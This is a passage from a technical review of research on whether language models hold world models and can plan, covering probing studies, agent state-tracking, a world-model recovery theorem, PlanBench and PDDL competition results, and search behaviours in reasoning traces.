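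To find out whether the models represent which actions are legal, Emami and colleagues stopped each plan at a random step and listed every possible next action, legal or not. The model read each action in turn, and a probe classified it from the activations. Illegal actions often made up more than 90 per cent of the list, so a probe that always answered "illegal" would look accurate. The researchers therefore used a different score:

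F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of actions the probe labels legal that really are legal, and recall is the share of legal actions it labels legal. A probe that labels every action illegal scores zero. The probes scored close to 1 from the middle layers onward, regardless of the model's training data.

The models therefore represent an action as illegal once they have processed it. This does not show that they check actions before choosing one, because the probe uses activations at the tokens of an action already in the text.

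### Uneven knowledge of the state

A second set of probes comes closer to testing for a world model. Emami and colleagues trained a separate probe for each fact about the state that follows an action, such as whether the hand is empty or whether C is on A. The text doesn't state these facts, so the model has to compute what the action changed.

In Blocksworld, the probe for an empty hand was almost perfect, and the other facts were fairly easy to read, except whether one particular block is on another. In Logistics, the hardest fact to read was where a package is. Both involve two objects that vary from case to case, while the easier facts involve at most one.

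The researchers acknowledge that some of this difference may arise because some facts are true less often than others. The hand is empty about half the time, but with five blocks there are 20 possible facts of the form "x is on y", and at most four of them can be true at once. The probes also had few examples to learn from, because the researchers took only one step from each of 166 test plans.

The low scores are also hard to reconcile with the success of the first set of probes. When C is clear and the hand is empty, unstacking C from another block is legal only if C is on that block. A model that distinguishes legal from illegal unstacking actions in this case must have some information about what C is resting on. It may store that information in a form that a simple probe can't read, or work it out only when an action makes it relevant.

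### Legal moves that lead nowhere

Emami and colleagues also examined the probabilities that the models gave to actions. They counted the test plans in which every legal next action ranked above every illegal one, and then gave the models larger problems than any in their training. The Blocksworld results were:

| Training data | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | Legal actions all ranked above illegal ones | Goal reached, 6 blocks |
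|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 99% | 36% | 53% |
| Optimal plans | 100% | 9% | 59% |

The 9 per cent figure is less bad than it looks, because a planner doesn't need to make bad moves likely merely for being legal. A model trained on optimal plans has learned to lift C first in the three-block problem, so it gives lifting B almost no probability, just as it does an impossible action. Its activations still distinguish the legal move from the impossible one.

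The results with six blocks are more informative because lifting a block has the same effects in a large problem as in a small one, so a model that had learned the rules and planned with them should handle an extra block. The model trained on plain random walks never reached the goal in these problems, although 72 per cent of its plans contained only legal actions. Emami and colleagues suggest that the new problems differed more from the random walks than from the other models' training data. The other two models solved more than half of the six-block problems but almost none with ten blocks.

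Probes could still distinguish legal from illegal actions in all three models on these larger problems, so a lack of information about which actions are legal probably did not cause the models' failures.

The researchers also trained versions that wrote out the full state after each action. This made no significant difference to the results of the legality probes, and it made planning worse in several cases. In Logistics, the models trained on random walks reached the goal in 5 per cent of problems, compared with 100 per cent without the written states. The longer examples probably caused much of this drop, since the average success rate rose to 97 per cent when the researchers added more training plans.

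Emami and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning partially recovers the world model. Their finding is more positive than that of Hirsch and colleagues, who reported that language models without such training were poor at predicting whether actions were legal and what effects they would have. But Emami and colleagues did not edit the representations they found, as researchers had done with the Othello board, so it is unclear whether the models use them to write plans. Their results also come from a single model of modest size.

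### Losing track of the state

An agent that knows exactly what each action does can still plan badly if it loses track of the current state. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) studied this in agents that keep a written record of the state. At each step, one call to the model reads the record and chooses an action, noting the action's expected preconditions and effects. Another call updates the record with what happened. A third checks the action but can't change it. The record has a fixed format, so the researchers could compare it with the simulator's true state after every step.

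The researchers used three simulated worlds. In the first, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. In the second, it walks through doors that may need keys or switches. In the third, it runs software tools that depend on each other's outputs. They varied how much the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on.

In the object-moving world, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with five things to track and never with 20 or more. Testing in smaller steps put its threshold at about 14. The threshold was about 10 for Llama-3 70B, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini is smaller and generally weaker than GPT-4o, so its higher threshold conflicts with Song and Cai's claim that stronger models reach the threshold later. All four models are small or old by current standards, so these numbers are a poor guide to how much the best agents can track.

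To find out what failed first, the researchers compared when the agent took its first invalid action with when the record's agreement with the true state, averaged over recent steps, fell below half in each failed run near the threshold. Across the three worlds and two models, the record failed first in 71 to 78 per cent of runs, both failed at the same step in most of the rest, and the invalid action came first in at most 3 per cent. The median lead was two steps. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in the object-moving world, the record's accuracy fell from 84 per cent three steps before the first invalid action to 39 per cent at the time of that action.

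Errors in the record could plausibly cause these invalid actions, because the agent reads the record when it chooses an action. But the fact that the record goes wrong first doesn't prove this, since another problem, such as general difficulty with a crowded prompt, could affect the record first and the choices soon after. Researchers could test this by correcting the record halfway through a run and checking whether the agent recovers.

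Song and Cai compare the sudden drop in success to water boiling, and argue that a steady build-up of errors would produce a smoother decline. This part of their case is weaker, because a small, gradual loss of reliability at each step can also look like a sudden collapse. If a task has 40 steps and every one must go right, an agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step succeeds 67 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent reliability it succeeds 13 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent only 1 per cent. The researchers also chose the object-moving world for their main experiments partly because pilot runs had shown a large drop there.

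### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Probes require access to a network's activations, and written records exist only in agents built to keep them. Richens and colleagues use neither. They prove that if an agent is competent enough, anyone who can set its goals and observe its choices can recover a world model from those choices.

Their theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It must also be competent at goals made up of several subgoals in order, including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Competence means that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance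 of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so an agent with δ = 0 is perfect.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and P̂ the observer's estimate of it. The theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The upper bound on the world model's error shrinks as the agent improves or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate world model if it performs just as well on deep enough goals.

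The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose one block in Blocksworld is wet, and the robot hand succeeds in lifting it 70 per cent of the time. The agent has learned this, but the observer doesn't know it. The observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways:

- press a red button, then lift the block successfully at most k times in ten attempts;
- press a green button, then lift it successfully more than k times in ten attempts.

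The agent must choose one of these before its first attempt, so the button it presses shows which result it treats as more likely. The observer repeats the question with different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Button a perfect agent presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

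The agent switches from green to red at k = 7, so the observer divides 7 by 10 and estimates the probability as 0.7. The observer doesn't need to see any attempt to lift the block.

The estimate happens to be exact in this example. The goal has a depth of 21, one for the button and two for each of the ten attempts, and for a perfect agent the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.14. With a hundred attempts, the limit falls to 0.05. An agent with δ = 0.5 might press the wrong button when the two chances are fairly close. It could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, which would give an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

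### Why short-sighted agents reveal nothing

The method fails for an agent that is competent only at goals it must reach with its next action. Suppose the goal is to be holding the wet block after one action, and the agent can use a firm grip or a loose one. It will choose the firm grip whether the chances of success are 70 and 20 per cent or 90 and 60 per cent. The agent needs to know only which grip is more likely to work, so an observer can't infer from its choice how often either one works.

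Richens and colleagues prove that no other method would do better. They consider a world where every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Optimal behaviour is therefore compatible with every probability from 0 to 1. Multi-step goals are different because the agent has to weigh one probability against another over many attempts, and the best choice depends on how large each one is.

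### What the theorem leaves open

The assumptions are demanding, although the proof uses only a small subset of the theorem's goals. Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.17 to 0.03 as the agents gained more experience and the procedure used deeper goals, even though each agent failed completely at some goals. But these agents already planned with a world model learned from experience, so the experiment shows that the recovery procedure works without showing that agents trained without a world model develop one.

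*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state, which is closer to the situation of a language-model agent. The extended proof requires δ to be below one half, because otherwise an agent that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin could qualify even though its choices revealed nothing. In the partly hidden world, the best strategy in the proof is to work out which button to press and then move at random until the attempts have happened. This requires the right probability but hardly any planning. The strategy works because the goals have no deadline, and Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if delay were penalized.

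Although the Manhattan networks' maps were incoherent, the networks are consistent with the theorem because it applies only to agents that are competent across a wider range of goals. The networks gave good directions on ordinary trips, but the ones trained on shortest routes failed when they had to reach the same destinations after forced detours.

Some researchers treat the theorem as a reason to build world models deliberately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, trains a language model to simulate the environments that agents work in. But as Richens and colleagues say, the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

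An agent could pass the button test with a list of eleven stored answers, "green" for k from 0 to 6 and "red" for k from 7 to 10. An observer would recover the same 0.7 from that list, although the agent never predicts what will happen when it lifts the block. The agent is model-free, even though its list contains the information in a world model.

An agent is less likely to rely on a list like this the more goals it handles. Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent could store a separate answer for each one. A broadly competent agent must compress its answers, and it could do so efficiently by storing the probability once and calculating from it. But other methods could also work, and the agent's choices don't show which one it uses.

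Researchers can test this by editing the agent's activations. If the agent stores the probability and uses it to choose, changing it from 0.7 to 0.3 should move the switch from k = 7 to k = 3 and change the agent's choices in every other task that involves lifting the wet block. If the agent uses a list of answers, there is no single number to change, and altering one answer would leave the others unchanged.

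## Classical planning benchmarks, from failure to parity

Richens and colleagues infer that an agent has a world model from its success at many goals. For several years, though, language models failed at problems that conventional planning programs solve in under a second, and planning researchers concluded that the models could not plan. The strongest models now solve much harder problems of the same kind about as often as the best of those programs.

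### PlanBench and the early failures

Early claims that language models could plan were mostly based on everyday tasks, such as moving things around a kitchen or organising a wedding. A model can write a sensible wedding plan by adapting the many it has read, and a human judge may not check that each step is possible. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) instead sets tasks for which a program can check the model's plan.

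A PlanBench prompt gives the rules of a small world, a starting state, and a goal. A program translates the model's answer into formal actions and checks that each one is legal and that the plan reaches the goal. The benchmark has about 26,250 prompts from two domains, Blocksworld and Logistics. The prompts test eight abilities, including writing a plan, finding an optimal plan, predicting the result of a given plan, and replanning after an unexpected change.

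In one published example, a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have orange on red. Four actions are enough: take yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4's plan was valid but took six actions because it also moved red to the table. This matches the rule of putting every block on the table before building.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3 solved 1 per cent of 600 Blocksworld problems, GPT-3.5 solved 6 per cent and GPT-4 solved 34 per cent. The problems had three to five blocks, and the prompt included one solved example. In Logistics, GPT-4 solved 14 per cent. When the researchers gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, 39 found a valid plan.

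GPT-4's plans had problems besides illegal moves. When the researchers checked them under much looser rules, in which every action is always possible and no action undoes anything, about 39 per cent still failed to reach the goal.

The most influential test replaced the meaningful names in a planning problem with misleading words or random strings and kept the problem's structure the same. Drew McDermott introduced such obfuscated tasks to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs worked from the rules. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* used a version in which "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and "hand empty" became "harmony". With no solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 ordinary problems, one problem with misleading words and none with random strings.

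### The approximate-retrieval argument

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a co-author of both studies, argued that language models of this period performed approximate retrieval, meaning that they assembled text resembling plans for similar problems without working out what each action does. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), Kambhampati's group also claimed that models cannot produce correct plans on their own because they have no internal world model.

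The main evidence came from obfuscation, which replaces the familiar names of actions with unfamiliar ones. The prompt contains every rule a planner needs, so a system that works from the rules should do equally well with either set of names. GPT-4 did far worse with the unfamiliar names, so its successes had probably depended on the familiar ones. An earlier model, Instruct-GPT3, also solved fewer problems when the researchers changed the example plan in its prompt but kept the rules the same.

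Kambhampati and colleagues also separated two parts of planning: knowing what actions are available and what they do, and arranging them so that they don't interfere with each other. Training text contains a lot of information about actions, which helps models with the first part. The second can require searching through many combinations, which the researchers held language models could not do.

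One reply is that names carry information for a language model. GPT-4 may have learned from ordinary text what unstacking does. In the obfuscated version, it has to learn that "feast" means lifting one block off another and ignore the word's usual meaning. A model could fail at this and still correctly predict the effects of actions that have their usual names.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested part of this reply by telling GPT-4 what each misleading word stood for. A model that could translate the problem and then plan should have scored about as well as on ordinary Blocksworld, but GPT-4 scored only 10 per cent. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could not reliably combine translation and planning, although it doesn't show what the model represented when the names were familiar.

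A model's failure to solve a planning problem is weak evidence about its internal representations. Emami and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models on plans, and the models represented which actions were legal even in problems they failed to solve. The models also solved nearly all new Blocksworld problems of a familiar size. GPT-3 had reached only 20 per cent after fine-tuning on 1,000 solved problems, which Kambhampati's group took as a sign that fine-tuning was of limited use for planning.

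Before 2024, researchers also tried to improve planning with prompts that contained worked reasoning. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) tested this with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on problems with increasing numbers of blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues call the technique brittle and say it does not scale reliably to larger problems.

### OpenAI's o1 in 2024

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, writes a long hidden reasoning trace before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues ran it on the 600 PlanBench problems. The best ordinary language model they had tested, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 per cent of the plain problems and less than 1 per cent of those with misleading names. With no example in the prompt, o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems, 52.8 per cent of those with misleading names and 37.3 per cent of those with random strings as names.

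Results in the Logistics domain were similar. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview solved 94 per cent of the plain tasks and 52 per cent of the obfuscated ones. The group described o1 as an approximate reasoner and kept the term "approximate retriever" for earlier models.

o1-preview still struggled with longer problems, solving 24 per cent of 110 plain Blocksworld problems that each needed at least 20 steps. It was also expensive, at about $42 per hundred problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every problem in the original set in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost. The journal version of the study, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), adds that other methods did just as well as o1 when the same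 money was spent on computation.

### Parity on competition tasks

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses a much harder test, with 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some need plans of more than 1,000 steps.

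Each model received the PDDL files for the domain and the task, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. A program called VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, even if a shorter one existed.

For comparison, the researchers ran three conventional planners, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204 tasks. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which both won tracks in the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234.

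GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. The open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 157, GPT-5 solved 205, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 233. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than any of the conventional planners. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks and GPT-5 solved 152, while GPT-4.1 solved none.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
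|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 12 | 31 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 25 | 3 | 18 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 30 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 38 | 44 | 33 | 40 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 36 | 28 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 45 | 38 | 44 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 152 | 231 |

A lead of 11 tasks out of 360 is small, particularly with a single attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, probably because of chance differences between attempts. "Parity" therefore describes the totals fairly, but they combine very different results.

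The language models did best in domains where a plan repeats the same few steps, such as Childsnack and Spanner. Childsnack involves making sandwiches and serving them to children, some of whom have allergies. Spanner involves collecting spanners and using them to tighten nuts. The conventional planners were well ahead in Sokoban and in Rovers, which involves coordinating several planetary rovers.

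In Miconic, an elevator takes passengers to their floors. Fetching one passenger at a time always works, and every conventional planner solved all 45 tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nine. It probably lost track of details in very long plans, since the method is easy to find. Still, GPT-5 wrote a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps, and several other valid plans by language models had more than 200.

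Language models also still need far more computing resources than conventional planners. The conventional planners run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time.

### Whether Gemini remembered the domains

The tasks were new, so the models could not have memorised the plans. They could still have memorised methods for solving problems in these domains, which planning researchers have written about for decades. Random names make a domain harder to recognise but leave its structure unchanged.

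Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces to see whether it recognised the obfuscated domains. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, for example by inferring Sokoban from a grid with objects to push. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

With random names, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised (down from 104 to 97) and seven fewer in the four it did not (down from 141 to 134). If it had coped with the random names mainly by recalling methods, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it did not recognise.

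This is good evidence against recall as the main explanation, but Gemini might recognise a domain without mentioning it in the trace. The unrecognised domains may also be easier to work out from their rules, especially repetitive ones such as Spanner.

Memory could explain more of GPT-5's performance. Its total fell by 41 per cent in the four domains that Gemini recognised and by 17 per cent in the others. GPT-5 may have used familiar names to recall methods for the best-known domains, although Corrêa and colleagues did not inspect its reasoning.

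### Separating difficulty from loss of meaning

A model might fail a planning task because the problem is hard or because the model doesn't understand the description. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tried to separate these causes. They measured structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan. A decades-old planning formula, which assumes that no action ever undoes anything, estimated this length well from the rules alone. Across three domains, its difficulty ranking had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true ranking.

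They then gave the open-weight model Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems at five levels of obfuscation. The shortest plan for each problem was the same at every level.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

Structural difficulty cannot explain this drop, because only the names changed. Qwen attempted every problem, but wrote more malformed and illegal actions as the names became less meaningful. The differences between neighbouring levels are too small to interpret with only 40 problems.

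Qwen 2.5-72B is an old model, and newer ones depend much less on names. When random strings replaced the names, GPT-4 kept none of its success on plain Blocksworld and o1-preview kept about 38 per cent. On the harder competition tasks, GPT-5 kept 74 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94 per cent. Kambhampati's description fits the early models much better than the current ones, though these figures are only roughly comparable because the tests differ.

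### Sliding tiles and single steps

Some small puzzles were still hard for models that did well on large competition tasks. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. The player slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. The puzzle has only 181,440 solvable positions, and none needs more than 31 moves.

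Without tools, GPT-5-Thinking solved 30 per cent of 50 puzzles with its best prompt, which demonstrated a simple search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with its best prompt. Most failures came from invalid moves, which suggests that the models failed to keep track of the board. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68 per cent when it was given up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, with feedback on the error and the length of the shortest solution. Its successful runs took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average.

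The researchers then gave each model the current board and a list of valid moves, so it didn't have to work out which moves were legal. They asked for one move, made it, and repeated the process. No model solved any puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run.

This result is weaker evidence against planning than it appears. The model saw only its previous move, so it had no record of earlier boards, and returning to one ended the run. It also had to make a new plan at every step. These models did not consistently choose good single moves, but a model that could plan a whole solution in one attempt might also fail this test.

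A similar gap appears in PDDL tasks. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compared models that wrote a complete plan with agents that acted one step at a time. With its best prompt, GPT-4o solved 77.5 per cent of the solvable tasks by writing a plan, but at most 40 per cent as an agent.

The agents could have read the task, written a full plan and then carried it out, so the environment did not force them to do worse. They could also check the current state at any time, but did so before only 7 per cent of their actions, even though an illegal action ended the run. None of the four models in this study was trained for long reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents.

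### Finding the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest one. They built Blocksworld problems in which the model has to free certain target blocks from tall towers and stack them on each other. When each tower contains at most one target, the shortest plan has a simple formula:

C = Σ 2 × depth(b) + 2 × (n − 1)

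Here depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b, and n is the number of targets. Each covering block takes two actions to remove, and each target except the bottom one takes two actions to stack. In one of the paper's problems, the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the shortest plan takes 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 targets, while LAMA failed or wrote increasingly wasteful plans beyond about 25 targets. Gemini also did well on versions of the problems rewritten as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks, although it began to fail at smaller problem sizes.

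Gemini's plans became less efficient when each tower contained two targets, so that work on one could affect the other. The same kind of interaction makes Sussman's anomaly difficult. Gemini solved about 58 per cent of these two-target problems, the same share as before, but it found the shortest plan for only 10 per cent, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than the shortest ones.

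Bohnet and colleagues also say that Gemini's successful plans for the single-target version are "strictly" the shortest possible. Their figures conflict with this, since Gemini found the shortest plan for only 21 per cent of those problems but solved about 58 per cent.

Across all its successful runs, Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that it simulates the plan step by step, but they can't rule out that it repeats a fixed pattern. The constant ratio is also evidence against an extensive search, because a model that explored and rejected many routes would probably need more tokens per step as the problems grew.

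*MindTopo* (2026) tests newer models on a different kind of problem, using puzzles about topological space that require reasoning and planning. GPT-6 Astra had the highest planning average on the main set, at 49.8 per cent. On the easy level it scored 82 per cent, compared with almost 100 per cent for people. These puzzles are too different from PDDL tasks to show whether newer models outperform conventional planners, but the results show that success on competition tasks does not carry over to every kind of planning.

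### What a correct plan can show

Planning researchers call the number of tasks a planner solves its coverage. A valid plan counts equally towards coverage whether the model recalled it, followed a general recipe for the domain, or predicted where different actions would lead and chose between them.

A model that solves new tasks with hundreds of objects is very unlikely to be recalling whole plans, but it could plausibly be following a learned recipe. In Blocksworld, Gemini's traces often contain the familiar rule of putting every block on the table and then building the towers. Following this rule with hundreds of blocks requires tracking the state accurately, but it doesn't require search.

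Sokoban is a better test, because no comparably simple rule solves every level. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, and 14 when the names were replaced with random ones. That is some evidence that it considers where its moves lead. However, the tasks contained from 1 to 78 boxes, and it may have solved mostly small ones.

Coverage also can't show that a model learned a world model in training, because the PDDL file in the prompt supplies one. The results on obfuscated tasks do show that Gemini can use a world model supplied in the prompt. In Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner, the names were meaningless and Gemini gave no sign of recognising the domain, so it had little to rely on except the stated rules. Even if it followed a recipe, it had to work that recipe out from what the actions do, which is hard to reconcile with approximate retrieval. It may well have done so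 in its written reasoning, which reached the 65,536-token limit on some tasks, so the results provide little evidence about latent planning.

A single score can also combine different skills. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) divides planning into eight subtasks, such as deciding whether an action is legal, predicting the state it leads to and judging whether a goal is reachable. It presents evidence for two distinct planning abilities. Two models with the same coverage could therefore differ in how well they predict the results of actions.

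Unsolvable tasks help show whether a model reasons about consequences, because one that only follows a recipe will keep writing steps towards a goal it can't reach. When Valmeekam and colleagues added an impossible condition to 100 Blocksworld goals, o1-preview recognised 27 per cent as unsolvable and wrote a full plan anyway for 54 per cent. In a version of Blocksworld with random names, it also wrongly declared 11.5 per cent of solvable problems impossible. The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised unsolvable tasks in only 9 per cent of attempts. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their results don't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5 can tell when no plan exists.

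## Planning written out in reasoning traces

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have planned in the reasoning trace it wrote before each answer. A trace is easier to study than a network's activations because it lists the options and their predicted outcomes. But a model can write out a plausible search through options and reach its answer some other way.

### Training on the final answer

Reasoning models go through three main stages of training: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (Yue, Chen and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). The model first learns to predict text, then practises on example answers, and finally earns rewards for answers that a program confirms are correct, such as maths solutions or working code. In the last stage, it typically makes several attempts at each problem. If two of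 eight attempts succeed, training makes the tokens in those two more likely and those in the other six less likely. A similar rule trained the Sokoban agent, but it applied to moves instead of tokens.

The reward usually depends only on the answer, so the trace doesn't have to be true, orderly or even readable. Training reinforces whatever writing habits tend to lead to correct answers.

In the usual set-up, the "state" is the text so far, and each action adds a token to it. *RL in Name Only?* argues that this set-up is so simple that it doesn't quite need reinforcement learning. The term P in the formal account of planning would be trivial here, because the next state is always the old text plus the new token. A model can therefore earn rewards without learning how anything outside the text responds to its actions, unless training also gives it tools or an environment to act in.

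### One choice in a star-shaped graph

A model has to do any look-ahead it doesn't write down within its fixed number of layers. The path-star task shows how difficult this can be even with only one choice to make. Several chains of numbered points, called arms, start from the same point, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given target.

Suppose one arm runs 1, 4, 7, 2 and another runs 1, 5, 3, 8. The model receives the links in random order (7→2, 1→5, 3→8, 1→4, 5→3, 4→7) and the target, 8. It has to write 1, 5, 3, 8. The only choice is whether to write 4 or 5 after 1. To choose correctly, the model has to trace the links back from 8 to 3 and from 3 to 5. After that, it can find each number by looking up a single link.

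In ordinary training, the model predicts each number given the correct earlier numbers. It soon learns to predict 3 and 8 by looking up one link. Only the 5 requires look-ahead, and this single token is too little for the model to learn to trace a whole arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who introduced the task in 2024, found that models trained this way choose the right arm no more often than chance. They took this as evidence that next-token prediction may be inadequate for planning.

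*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that such models can learn the task. Small transformers still failed on the original version, even with only nine points, but several minor changes to the training made small graphs learnable. One change was to vary the target. If the model sometimes has to reach 5 or 3 instead of 8, it can learn to trace back no links, then one, then two. Hiding some of the earlier numbers during training also worked, because the model could no longer rely on single lookups. The models were still trained on next-token prediction, so that training method can't be what makes the task unlearnable. None of the changes scaled well to larger graphs.

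The task becomes easy if the model writes the arm backward before it answers. From 8 it looks up 3, and from 3 it looks up 5, so it has already written the answer when it has to choose between 4 and 5. Each number it writes replaces a lookup that would otherwise have to fit inside the network's layers. But when Frydenlund trained models to list the points of the arm in any order first, they didn't discover the backward order and succeeded only on small graphs.

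In another version, the models had to write the first point of each arm next to its last point. They found both sets of points but could not match them up, although this required no choice between arms. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing the arm, not planning. I would put this less strongly, since a planner needs to predict where a choice leads, and following an arm to its end is a way of doing that. The result does show that these models can fail before they compare options.

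### Habits that rewards can strengthen

Reward training can likewise strengthen a useful step only if the model sometimes writes it. To study this, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. They used another language model to look for four behaviours in the traces.

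| Behaviour | What it could look like in this puzzle |
|---|---|
| Subgoal setting | Decide to combine the two large numbers first |
| Verification | Work out a result and check it against 32 |
| Backtracking | Give up on adding 25 and 30, and try subtracting |
| Backward chaining | Notice that 32 is 8 × 4, and look for a way to make 8 |

Both models began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reward training, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama about 30 per cent. Qwen verified and backtracked more as it improved, while Llama rarely showed any of the four behaviours during training.

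To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that contained them. After reward training, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Traces padded to the same length with placeholder tokens left it at about 30 to 35 per cent, so length alone did not help. Traces that contained the behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

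This is good evidence that models can learn a way of searching from examples and that rewards can then make it effective. The evidence comes from small models playing one game, although Llama also caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on general mathematical text containing many examples of the same behaviours.

When Llama started with all four behaviours, reward training strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Qwen at first checked its work in writing, noting for example that a result was too high, but later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Counting such remarks would therefore understate how much Qwen was still evaluating its attempts.

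Later studies track similar behaviours but have a related weakness, because they don't count how often a behaviour recurs within a response. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each behaviour at most once per response, and *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) reports the share of responses that contain each one.

### How well models search in writing

A model can backtrack often and still search badly. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) defines a systematic search as one that follows the rules of the problem at every step, reaches a solution, and includes no unnecessary steps. A step that rules out a dead end counts as necessary.

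They use a simple calculation to show why careless search can look reliable on easy problems. Suppose a problem requires a series of two-way choices, and at each one the model has some chance of overlooking the branch that leads to a solution. Its chance of finding at least one solution is

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

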